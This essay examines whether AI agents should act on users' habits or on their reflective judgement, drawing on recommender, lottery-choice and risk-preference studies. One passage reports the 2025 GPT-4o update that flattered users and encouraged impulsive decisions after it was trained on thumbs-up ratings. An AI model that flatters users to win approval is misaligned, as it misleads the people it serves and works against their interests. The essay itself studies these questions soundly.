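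In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to receive the post that the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or one picked at random. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues then compared the two kinds among the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The recommender based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

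| Measure | Recommended for actual preference | Recommended for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

So people were less keen to read the article that matched their ideals and enjoyed it less, but they thought better of it and of the service afterwards. (Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen it, which allowed a fair comparison of the reactions.)

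The result is encouraging for an agent that follows what users think they should do, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment measured "actual" preference with another survey question, not a record of what people had done, so it compared two things that people say about themselves. "Ideally" also doesn't mean quite the same thing as "should". Someone may wish she were the sort of person who wants to read about pensions without thinking that she ought to spend this evening doing it. This is the difference between Frankfurt's therapist, who wants to feel a craving, and his addict, who wants to act on one of his desires.

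The comparison was also a little uneven. Khambatta and colleagues used their first sample to check what the two recommenders would have offered people when their choices differed. The article chosen for actual preference beat the other by only 4.4 points on how much people actually wanted it, while the article chosen for ideal preference won by 14.8 points on how much people ideally wanted it. A recommender better at finding what people actually wanted might have got more clicks and more enjoyment, and perhaps more goodwill too.

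The measures of benefit are also close to the definition of an ideal, so it would have been surprising if people had said that articles they ideally wanted to read left them worse off. Willingness to pay is less open to this objection, but nobody paid anything. People said they would pay an extra 35 cents a month for an imaginary subscription to a service they had used once.

A company that tested the two recommenders against each other on engagement would probably choose the one its users valued less, because of the 12-percentage-point difference in clicks.

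### Following, liking and replying

On a real platform, people make several kinds of choice, and these can conflict. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each post, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

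The second set matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts may have asked for an angry feed. Compared with the recent posts, the algorithm picked more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said its political posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts it selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their feed, so the time people spent did not match the preferences they reported.

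Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's existing opinions. An agent that asks people what they want to see could therefore leave them better tempered but less well informed about what others think.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts the users could have seen. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts conflicted slightly with their values, with a correlation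 of −0.15.

The likely reason is that the algorithm learns more from some kinds of behaviour than others. People tended to like and repost things that fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, and for Democrats it was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who regularly argues with posts she disagrees with may therefore be shown more of them.

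Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch, and they had only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. In a second study, the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly instead of conflicting with them. But the contrast between following and replying suggests that "copy what she does" is too crude a rule, even for someone who trusts behaviour over words. Following an account is a decision about what to see in future, like adding a film to the list at Quickflix, while a reply is a reaction to something already on the screen. An agent that gave more weight to choices like following would come closer to what people say they value, without having to ask them.

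### When the system has interests of its own

The discussion so far assumes that the platform is only mistaken about its users. An experiment on recommended lotteries gives some idea of what changes when the system also serves the platform's interests. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured the risk attitudes of 284 people and then had them choose from lists of lotteries with prizes of up to $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by their expected utility for the person choosing. The other also considered what each lottery would cost a platform that had to pay the prizes, and moved cheaper ones up the list.

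With the second algorithm, people chose lotteries that paid $0.70 less on average. They noticed a difference, since they took the top lottery only 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the first algorithm. But after ten rounds with each, they would pay an average of only 14 cents for the better one, and the amount had little to do with how much they stood to gain from it. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between algorithms may not be enough to protect them. The prices in the experiment make this hard to judge. The better algorithm never added enough to winnings to cover its price, so even someone who saw the difference clearly had a good reason to pay nothing.

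The second algorithm's method is more worrying for anyone who hopes an agent will adopt its user's attitude to risk. It had an accurate measure of each person's attitude and used it to find bets that suited her and were cheap to provide. A cautious person got safe lotteries with poor average winnings. She would have recognised her own caution in the list without knowing that it was costing her money. An agent can therefore match its user's risk attitude exactly and still not be acting for her, and no amount of better data about her preferences would fix that.

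### Assistants that flatter

Chatbots learn from approval more than from clicks. In a common method of training, people compare two answers, and the developer fits a score $r$ to each answer such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The developer then trains the model to give answers with high scores. Shirali points out that this assumes people's preferences are consistent, so that what they approve of is what serves them.

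On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

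The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the results looked good. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up is a stated opinion as well as an action, so this wasn't simply a case of trusting behaviour over words. But it shows only whether a person likes this reply now. Someone who asks whether to leave her job and start a business may be delighted to be called a visionary, and press the button. If asked a month later whether she wants an assistant that talks to her like that, she could well say no. Similarly, in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, readers on average rated the articles recommended for actual preference higher for enjoyment but lower for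 whether they had left them better off. For an agent that learns from ratings, the wording and timing of the question may matter as much as the choice between asking people and watching them.

OpenAI had published a rule against this behaviour two months before the update. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, required them to help users and not to flatter them or agree with everything they say. Training on a different signal can pull a model away from the behaviour its developer's written standards describe.

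Anthropic addresses the conflict between short-term and reflective wishes more directly in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Claude should hold people's attention only as a trusted friend does, someone we return to because the friendship is good for us and not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. A person who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it herself.

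What someone *would* endorse on reflection is closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to what she says she should do. It raises the same problem as the case of Joe and his cream cake, since there may be no fact about what he would endorse if he thought about it for long enough. A model's prediction of the answer could easily reflect its developer's opinions instead of the user's.

The constitution addresses part of this problem. Under it, ordinary reliance is no longer fine when the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or when Claude can reasonably infer that her dependence isn't good for her. In the first case Claude acts on a judgement she has expressed, as a proxy agent should. In the second it acts on its own view of her interests, which may be kind and right, but it isn't deferring to her. The traveller falls under the first case if her agent treats "I should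 leave earlier" as a request for help, and under the second if it decides by itself that running for planes is bad for her.

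## Which of these targets can an agent learn?

An agent can follow its user's habits or judgement only if it can find out what they are. The most direct evidence comes from Ellis and Huang, who compared an agent that had a record of people's choices with one that had their written instructions. The agent with the record was slightly better at predicting what people chose next, but that doesn't show which agent represented them better.

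### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In early 2026, American adults recruited online chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt describing how they like to choose, for an AI agent that would later choose for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Each participant's bonus depended on a choice made by them or one of their agents, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write a helpful prompt. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their prompts and 6 whose prompts contained nothing useful, which left 267.

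For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the prompt. Each copy then predicted the 13 later choices. The match rate is the share it got right.

| What the prediction was based on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| Her own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
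| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. Giving the agent her prompt raised that by only 6 percentage points, and giving it her choices raised it by 9. The 3-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Some choices were much more informative than others. Given two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs designed to produce inconsistencies like the Allais choices, the agent did as well as it did with a written prompt. Two choices from the easy pairs weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone chooses the same way on those.

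The prompts did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a prompt from the same 13 choices, following the same instructions, an agent given that prompt did about as well as one given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude was also more likely to use words like "expected" and "value", while people favored words like "highest" and "chance". Some participants may also have made little effort, since they could move on after a minute. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own, although GPT-5.4 predicted well when given Claude's prompts.

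The record of choices worked better for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. The difference depended partly on how many Allais-type inconsistencies (up to four) appeared in someone's first 13 choices. For people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with inconsistencies have more complicated preferences. Someone who follows expected utility only has to explain how much she values different amounts of money, while others also have to explain how they treat probabilities. Some people with inconsistencies may have been careless, which would help explain why both agents did worse with them.

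Letting users pick the agent didn't solve the problem. Each participant chose one of the two agents to act for her. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which isn't reliably better than chance. 82% of participants picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they seem to have cared about accuracy but misjudged it.

### When the prompt and the choices disagree

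A real agent will often have both kinds of information. The two Claude agents made different predictions on 25% of the questions, and the two GPT agents on 28%. Ellis and Huang then gave each model both the choices and the prompt. On the questions where its two agents had differed, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang link this gap to training, since Anthropic's method puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but a comparison of two models can't show that training is the cause.

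We can work out roughly how often each source was right. Every question had two possible answers, so whenever the Claude agents disagreed, exactly one of them was correct. The agent with the choices was right on 3% more of all the questions, so it must have won about 14 of the 25 percentage points in dispute, and the agent with the prompt about 11. That means the choices were right in about 56% of the disagreements, yet Claude usually sided with the prompt. (When the two agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time, so a disagreement is a good moment to ask the user.)

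Following the prompt over the user's past behavior seems like a mistake if the goal is to predict her, but it could be right if she meant her instructions to overrule her habits. A developer who gives an agent both her instructions and evidence of her habits, without specifying which takes priority, leaves that decision to the model's training, so different models will act differently for the same user.

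### What the match rate can't show

Suppose a participant knows she is drawn to long shots and regrets it. She writes "never take the long shot" in her agent's prompt, then takes three of them in the second round. The agent gets those three questions wrong because it did what she asked, and the result looks the same as if she had described herself badly.

This probably didn't happen often. Ellis and Huang asked people to describe their preferences, not what they thought they should choose, and few people have regrets about small lotteries that they can act on within half an hour. The experiment is good evidence about how people communicate preferences they endorse. Ellis and Huang note that stated and revealed preferences may differ in other settings, because of present bias or a wish to look good, and that it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers.

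Researchers could test how well an agent can learn people's considered judgement by asking them which lottery in each new pair they think they *should* take, then scoring both agents against those answers. The agent given the written prompts might well score higher.

The later lotteries were also slight variations on the earlier ones. An agent that has seen the traveller book 13 airport taxis is in a similar position when it books the fourteenth, but it knows much less about how she would choose a mortgage.

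Written preferences may be harder to use outside the laboratory, where people often state them in general terms. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who said a quality was important gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on that quality when a computer measured the text. Specific requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. "Ninety minutes before" is a specific request, while "I should be more careful about flights" leaves the agent to decide what careful means.

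### Watching, asking and offering imaginary bets

Clatterbuck and colleagues review three ways to fit an agent to its user's risk attitude. In imitation learning, the agent observes what the user does and either copies it or infers the goals behind it. In prompting, she tells the agent what she wants. In preference modelling, she compares options the agent shows her, and the agent fits a model to her answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues judge the data behind each method by its validity (whether it measures the intended attitude) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

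Observed behaviour does well on validity, but the record is often incomplete. A trading app may list the shares a user bought but not the others she considered. If an agent assumes she compared everything on the market, it will infer preferences she never formed. Prompting avoids this if she knows her own attitude and can describe it. Even then, language models tend to apply instructions too widely, so an agent told to be cautious with her savings might also be cautious when choosing a restaurant.

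Preference modelling suits people who know what they like when they see it but can't describe it, as many of us do with music. With risk, though, it usually means asking about imaginary bets. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a travel planner that offers two itineraries:

- a long layover, with a 40% chance of a 14-hour trip and a 60% chance of a 16-hour trip
- a short layover, with a 40% chance of an 8-hour trip and a 60% chance of a 20-hour trip

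Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a cautious traveller would pick the first. The planner could change the numbers until she switches, to estimate how much extra travel time she would accept to avoid the risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on questions about imaginary choices. Holt and Laury's gambling experiment showed that such choices are a poor guide to real ones. Results also vary with the method of asking, and even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes.

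A much cruder question seems to work better. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed a 2004 survey that asked 22,019 people in Germany to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. To check whether the answers matched behaviour, the researchers asked 450 other people the same question and then offered them real bets. Each person chose repeatedly between a 50% chance of €300 and a certain amount that rose in steps from nothing to €190. People who had rated themselves more willing to take risks required a larger certain amount to give up the gamble.

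In the large survey, the general question also predicted who held shares, worked for themselves, played sports and smoked. Questions about one area of life predicted behaviour in that area better than the general question did. For example, willingness to take health risks was the best predictor of smoking. The 2005 version of *Individual Risk Attitudes* reports that a standard lottery question did not predict every behaviour studied.

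However, a survey of 22,000 people can detect a connection too weak to reveal much about any one of them. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. On a scale where 1 would mean no random error, they estimated a reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

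This supports the view that self-descriptions are steadier. But their average correlation with people's choices in such tasks was only about 0.1 or less, so one accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in the other. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two measures of the same thing. Random error isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well different measures agreed.

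The general question therefore gives an agent fairly steady information about how its user sees herself. That is different from what she does and from what she thinks she should do. The traveller might describe herself as a risk-taker while wishing she weren't one.

### Sorting users into a few classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the crude question anyway. The user rates her willingness to take risks, and her answer puts her in one of five classes, each with its own preset behaviour. For international flights, the classes might look like this:

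| Willingness to take risks | Arrival before departure |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | 1 hour |

The agent could later adjust to her in one area, such as travel, without assuming that the adjustment also applies to her investments. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that matching users to ready-made classes may work better than learning alone. If an agent builds a detailed profile from a little inconsistent data, much of the detail will be noise, which will make its predictions worse. A rough class picks up less of that noise.

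The 2026 experiment gives this proposal some support. The economic model in it, which describes a person's caution with an estimated risk parameter, predicted her choices as well as Claude did from the full record. If such a simple profile is enough, rounding it off to one of five classes may not lose much. (The result counts against another expectation of Clatterbuck and colleagues, that machine learning would probably do better than a fixed theory of risk.)

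However, Ellis and Huang estimated that parameter from 13 real choices of the kind the model then had to predict. A class based on a general self-description might do much worse, because such descriptions are only weakly related to lottery choices. Researchers could test this by giving an agent only the person's answer on the 0–10 scale. The agent probably wouldn't do much better than the 65% it achieves with no information. On the other hand, lottery choices may be a poor guide to when someone wants to leave for the airport.

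For now, the two works support similar practices. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend asking simple questions about the area the agent will work in, as close as possible to real decisions, and the experiment suggests that a couple of well-chosen questions can be enough. A travel agent could ask its user to choose between two real itineraries, and use the broad class only for decisions it knows nothing about.

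Averages for groups of people are a poorer starting point. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider using them as defaults, and report that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more cautious. Dohmen and colleagues found that both groups tend to be less cautious, so an agent with these defaults would adjust in the wrong direction. Even with that corrected, gender, age and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in people's answers.

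Clatterbuck and colleagues also favour what people do over what they say. If a user's behaviour differs greatly from her self-description, they suggest that the agent may move her to another class. Suppose the traveller rates herself 3 out of 10, and the agent books her taxi to arrive four hours before an international flight. It then discovers that she usually arrives less than an hour before, and moves her to the most risk-loving class. That would be sensible if she had misdescribed herself. But if her answer expressed how careful she wants to be, the agent has discarded the more useful information.

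### Why behaviour fits any preference

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour wouldn't show which of her choices were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand.

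She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. Either aim would explain her call, even though the two are opposites in this hand.

We could find out by watching Alice play when she knows what Bob has. But this works only if we assume that she acts sensibly once she knows. Without some assumption about how well a person pursues her aims, more observation never settles what those aims are. The traveller's 50 minutes has at least four explanations:

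| What she wants | How well she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To wait less, even if she misses 1 flight in 10 | Perfectly |
| To arrive 90 minutes before departure | Badly, because she stays in bed |
| To miss her flights | Terribly, because she catches 9 out of 10 |
| Nothing in particular | She just repeats a habit |

We can extend each explanation to cover anything else she does, by adding detail about how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann put this formally. Let $R$ be what a person wants, and let $p$ be her planner, the process that turns what she wants into behaviour. If $\pi$ is what she does in every possible situation, then

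$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. For any $R$ at all, there is a planner that produces $\pi$, such as one that ignores $R$ and always does the same things. There is also a reversed planner, $-p$, which treats every aim as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If she has the opposite aims as well, the two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So someone who competently pursues her aims behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite aims and gets everything backwards.

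It is tempting to rule out the silly explanations by choosing the simplest one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Reversing both the aims and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. It is also very simple to say that a person wants exactly what she does. The plausible explanation of the traveller is longer, because it has to specify how tempting her bed is and how much that varies from one morning to the next. (Their proofs assume a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly, and their claim that plausible explanations are always longer is an argument, not a proof.)

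An agent that only copies its user can ignore this problem, because it has to predict $\pi$ but not explain it. The problem arises when an agent tries to do better than its user by her own standards, since it could match 100% of her choices and still not know which ones to correct. It also arises when the agent has to work out what she would want in a situation unlike any it has seen.

### What assumptions and questions add

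An agent can infer preferences from behaviour only with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. It can't learn these from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, which is why we don't conclude that the traveller is trying to miss her flights.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people usually choose what is best for them but make random slips, mostly when the options are close in value. This assumption fails when someone keeps making the same mistake. If the traveller stays in bed every morning, the agent will conclude that she prefers to. Some researchers instead build in a particular weakness, such as present bias, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. This can work well if they pick the right weakness, but they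 have to decide beforehand what counts as one.

Asking questions can help the agent choose between the explanations in the table. If the traveller sincerely says that she should arrive 90 minutes before departure, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Her answer is also behaviour, and someone who secretly wanted to miss her flights might say the same thing. The agent therefore has to assume that she means it, but this is a modest assumption that we make in nearly every conversation.

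Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's own view of how rational she is. People judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and an argument can change some people's minds about the Allais choices. This is a serious problem for an agent trying to infer a fixed preference from everything its user says and does, because it can't tell which of her answers to keep. It matters less to an agent that wants her considered judgement, because she can revise it and the agent can ask again.

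An agent can therefore learn what its user does by watching her, and much of what she thinks she should do by asking her. Questions about particular decisions are probably the most useful. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an investing agent could ask which of two past trades was better. Her answers would start to show which of her choices she stands by, which her trading record can't show.

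Watching also becomes less informative once the agent is in charge. After a year of automatic bookings, the traveller's record will consist mostly of taxis that the agent chose and she didn't cancel. If the agent treats these as her choices, it will find more and more evidence that it was right from the start. To keep learning about her, it would have to leave some bookings to her.

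## Is there a defensible target between the two?

An agent could aim for something between what its user does and what she thinks she should do. The traveller arrives 50 minutes before departure but thinks she should allow 90, so the agent could get her there 70 minutes before. The midpoint is the simplest compromise, but it is hard to justify.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose that arriving 50, 70 or 90 minutes early gives her a 10%, 4% or 1% chance of missing the flight, and that a missed flight is as bad for her as $C$ minutes of waiting. If she cares only about average results, each plan costs her the wait plus the chance of missing the flight times $C$:

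$$50 + 0.10C \qquad\quad 70 + 0.04C \qquad\quad 90 + 0.01C$$

Arriving at 70 minutes instead of 50 takes 20 more minutes of her time and lowers the chance of a missed flight by 6 percentage points, so it is worth it only if $C$ is above 20 ÷ 0.06, or about 333. Arriving at 90 instead of 70 takes another 20 minutes and lowers the chance by only 3 points, so $C$ has to be above 20 ÷ 0.03, or about 667.

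Avoiding a missed flight is worth less than 333 minutes to her if her behaviour reflects what she wants, and more than 667 if her judgement does. The compromise is best only if the true value is between those figures, and nothing she has said or done suggests that it is.

The answer also depends on what the agent averages. Her two arrival times average 70 minutes. Her two risks average 5.5%, which corresponds to about 65 minutes if the risk falls steadily between 50 and 70 minutes. The agent could also average two valuations, say 200 for her behaviour and 1,000 for her judgement, which gives 600 and makes 70 minutes the best arrival time. But a valuation of 2,000 fits her judgement just as well, and using it raises the average to 1,100 and the best arrival time to 90 minutes.

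A better argument for 70 is that the agent doesn't know which number to trust. Suppose she has a single valuation, and the agent thinks it equally likely to be 200 or 1,000.

| Arrival before departure | Cost if $C$ is 200 | Cost if $C$ is 1,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 70 | 150 | 110 |
| 70 minutes | 78 | 110 | 94 |
| 90 minutes | 92 | 100 | 96 |

Seventy minutes is wrong whichever valuation is hers, but never by much, so it has the lowest average cost. It is therefore reasonable to book seventy minutes while the agent is still finding out which valuation is hers. If the agent becomes 90% sure that $C$ is 200, it should go back to 50 minutes.

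A hedge like this also works only if there is a sensible middle option. Emily keeps skipping the laboratory but believes she should finish her doctorate, and she would gain little from completing half of it.

### One false belief behind both numbers

The traveller may not know the real chances. Suppose that when she books a taxi in the morning, she remembers the trips that went smoothly and estimates her chances of missing the flight at 3%, 2% and 1%. When she says what she should do, she remembers the flights she missed and estimates the chances about right. Let $C$ be 800 throughout.

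| Arrival before departure | Cost by her morning beliefs | Cost by the real chances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 74 | 130 |
| 70 minutes | 86 | 102 |
| 90 minutes | 98 | 98 |

Fifty minutes is best given her morning beliefs, but 90 is best given the real chances. Any single valuation between 667 and 2,000 now explains both her behaviour and her judgement, so she has no conflicting preferences to average. If the agent tells her the real chances when she books, she will presumably choose 90 minutes herself.

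If she held the false belief all day, she would also think 50 minutes was right. Her behaviour and judgement would then agree, and both would be mistaken. An agent that looks for errors only where the two conflict would miss the mistake.

Correcting beliefs doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose that $C$ is 300 and she always knows the real chances. The three plans have expected costs of 80, 82 and 93, so she chooses to arrive 50 minutes early. But perhaps she is more cautious when she reflects. In Buchak's model, a very cautious person might cube the probability of catching the flight, which has the same effect as raising the chances of missing it to about 27%, 12% and 3%. The plans then cost her about 131, 105 and 99, so she thinks she should arrive 90 minutes early. She has the facts right and dislikes missing flights equally in both cases, so nothing the agent could tell her would settle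 which attitude to risk is hers.

### Correcting what she would call a mistake

These two cases suggest that the agent should copy its user except where she would acknowledge an error. It would correct the traveller's belief that she rarely misses flights, because she would be surprised to see her record, but it would leave her attitude to risk alone. The agent can't find these errors just by watching her, so it has to show her something, such as her record, and see how she responds.

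This avoids the main objection to overriding behaviour, since each correction uses her own standards. But the agent could instead start from her judgement and correct the errors she would acknowledge there. Perhaps she says 90 minutes because she thinks the security queue is longer than it is. The two versions of the rule tend to give the same answer when the conflict comes from false beliefs. If it comes from two attitudes to risk, the first version still gives 50 minutes and the second 90, so the rule doesn't resolve that part of the disagreement.

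The word "would" is also a problem, because an agent that can't ask her before it acts has to predict what she would admit to. A developer who is sure that everyone should be punctual will predict a lot of admissions. Even real admissions can mean little, as when Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their bets to fit a nonsensical rule. The agent can reduce this risk by giving her facts instead of verdicts. For example, it can tell her that she missed three of her last thirty flights and let her decide whether that is too many.

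### Planning for what she will really do

People can admit a mistake and go on making it. An agent might therefore aim for what its user thinks she should do, and use her behaviour to predict how far she will go along with it.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) shows that people who plan without a good forecast can lose money. The study covers 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee, usually between $70 and $85, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who paid the full monthly fee went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. About 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss was about $600 over the course of a membership.

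They had probably expected to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and those who used a health club forecast an average of 9.5 visits for the following month. Members in the club records averaged 4.2, though these were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. At 9.5 visits, the monthly fee would have been good value. When told to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 chose the pass.

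Suppose one of these members has an agent and thinks she should exercise ten times a month. An agent that copies her renews the monthly contract because she has always bought it. An agent that follows her judgement also renews it, because it is the cheapest way to pay for ten visits. In both cases she still goes four times. An agent that separates her aim of ten visits from the forecast of four buys the pass, which saves her about $32 a month. It then tries to help her reach ten visits in some other way, perhaps by booking a class with a friend.

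The forecast has to cover what she would do under each option. An extra visit is free with a monthly contract but costs $10 with a pass, so she might go less often with a pass. The clubs didn't record how often people with passes came, and the $600 figure was calculated on the assumption that members would have made the same number of visits either way. If she went only three times a month with a pass, the monthly contract would cost her about $45 more and get her 1.3 extra visits, which she might think were worth the money.

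Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard case, in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. But if she agreed, she would in fact never write the comments, and the student would get no job.

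Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she *can* do. Actualists hold that she should decline, because what matters is what she *would* do. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defend the second view in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. It implies that the professor ought to agree and write the comments, yet ought not to agree. This is awkward because we normally assume that if someone ought to do two things together, she ought to do each of them. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their reply that the right set of options depends on the question being asked, and "Should she agree?" is a different question from "Should she agree and then write the comments?"

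An agent that answers the professor's e-mail doesn't have to settle this dispute. Possibilists think she should agree because writing the comments is up to her. Her agent doesn't control whether she writes them. It can only accept or decline for her, and must take what she does next as given. A possibilist could therefore say both that the professor ought to agree and that anyone who knows her well should advise her not to.

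In practice the agent will know only roughly how likely she is to follow through. *Probabilism* tries to resolve the philosophical dispute by treating the future as open, and an agent needs probabilities in any case. Suppose the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0. Accepting is then better than declining if the chance that she writes the comments is above 60%. The agent can also raise that chance before it answers, for example by asking her to choose an afternoon for the work.

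A forecast can be self-fulfilling. If the agent declines every request because its user has let people down before, she never gets the chance to improve her record. The agent could occasionally accept small requests, where a broken promise would do little harm, and see whether she follows through.

If the traveller usually keeps her taxi waiting for 25 minutes, the agent can plan around this by simply ordering it 25 minutes before she needs to leave. She should know about this arrangement, even though knowing may weaken it. If she finds out by accident that her agent has been lying about the time, she will have a good reason to ignore the next thing it tells her.

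### Asking her which to follow

When the two conflict, the agent can ask her about it. The hedging example shows roughly what her answer is worth. If $C$ is equally likely to be 200 or 1,000, booking 70 minutes gives an expected loss of 94 minutes. If she tells the agent which it is, the agent can book 50 minutes when $C$ is 200 and 90 when it is 1,000, with losses of 70 and 100 minutes, or 85 on average. Her answer therefore saves about 9 minutes a trip, as long as it stays true. A question about a taxi that takes a minute to answer is clearly worth asking, but a question about every restaurant booking may not be.

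Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell its user how likely that outcome was and ask whether she wants it to keep deciding the same way. They think this would reveal more about her attitude to risk than asking her to rate the outcome, because knowing the probability helps her tell a bad decision from bad luck.

However, an agent that asks only after bad outcomes will hear only from a user who has just had one. If the traveller's agent consults her after each missed flight but never after a dull wait at the gate, it will probably push her towards earlier and earlier taxis. It could also consult her after ordinary trips, or show her how many hours she spent at the gate and how many flights she missed over a whole year.

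She also needs enough time and attention to think. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to ask for approval at the last second, mainly to avoid legal liability. Their example of a bad handover is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, which sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the crash. An agent that messages her at six in the morning with "Taxi outside. Delay it?" makes a far less serious version of the same mistake, because it appears to consult her but does so when she is least able to form a view.

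By choosing when to ask, the agent favours either the traveller's plan from the night before or her wish in the morning to stay in bed. It could ask her at some neutral time which of the two answers should count. She may reply that the evening one should, and that the agent should ignore her if she tries to change it.

### Letting her tie her own hands

That reply is an instruction to bind her in advance. It gives the agent her permission to prefer her habits over her opinions, or the reverse, which neither of them provides.

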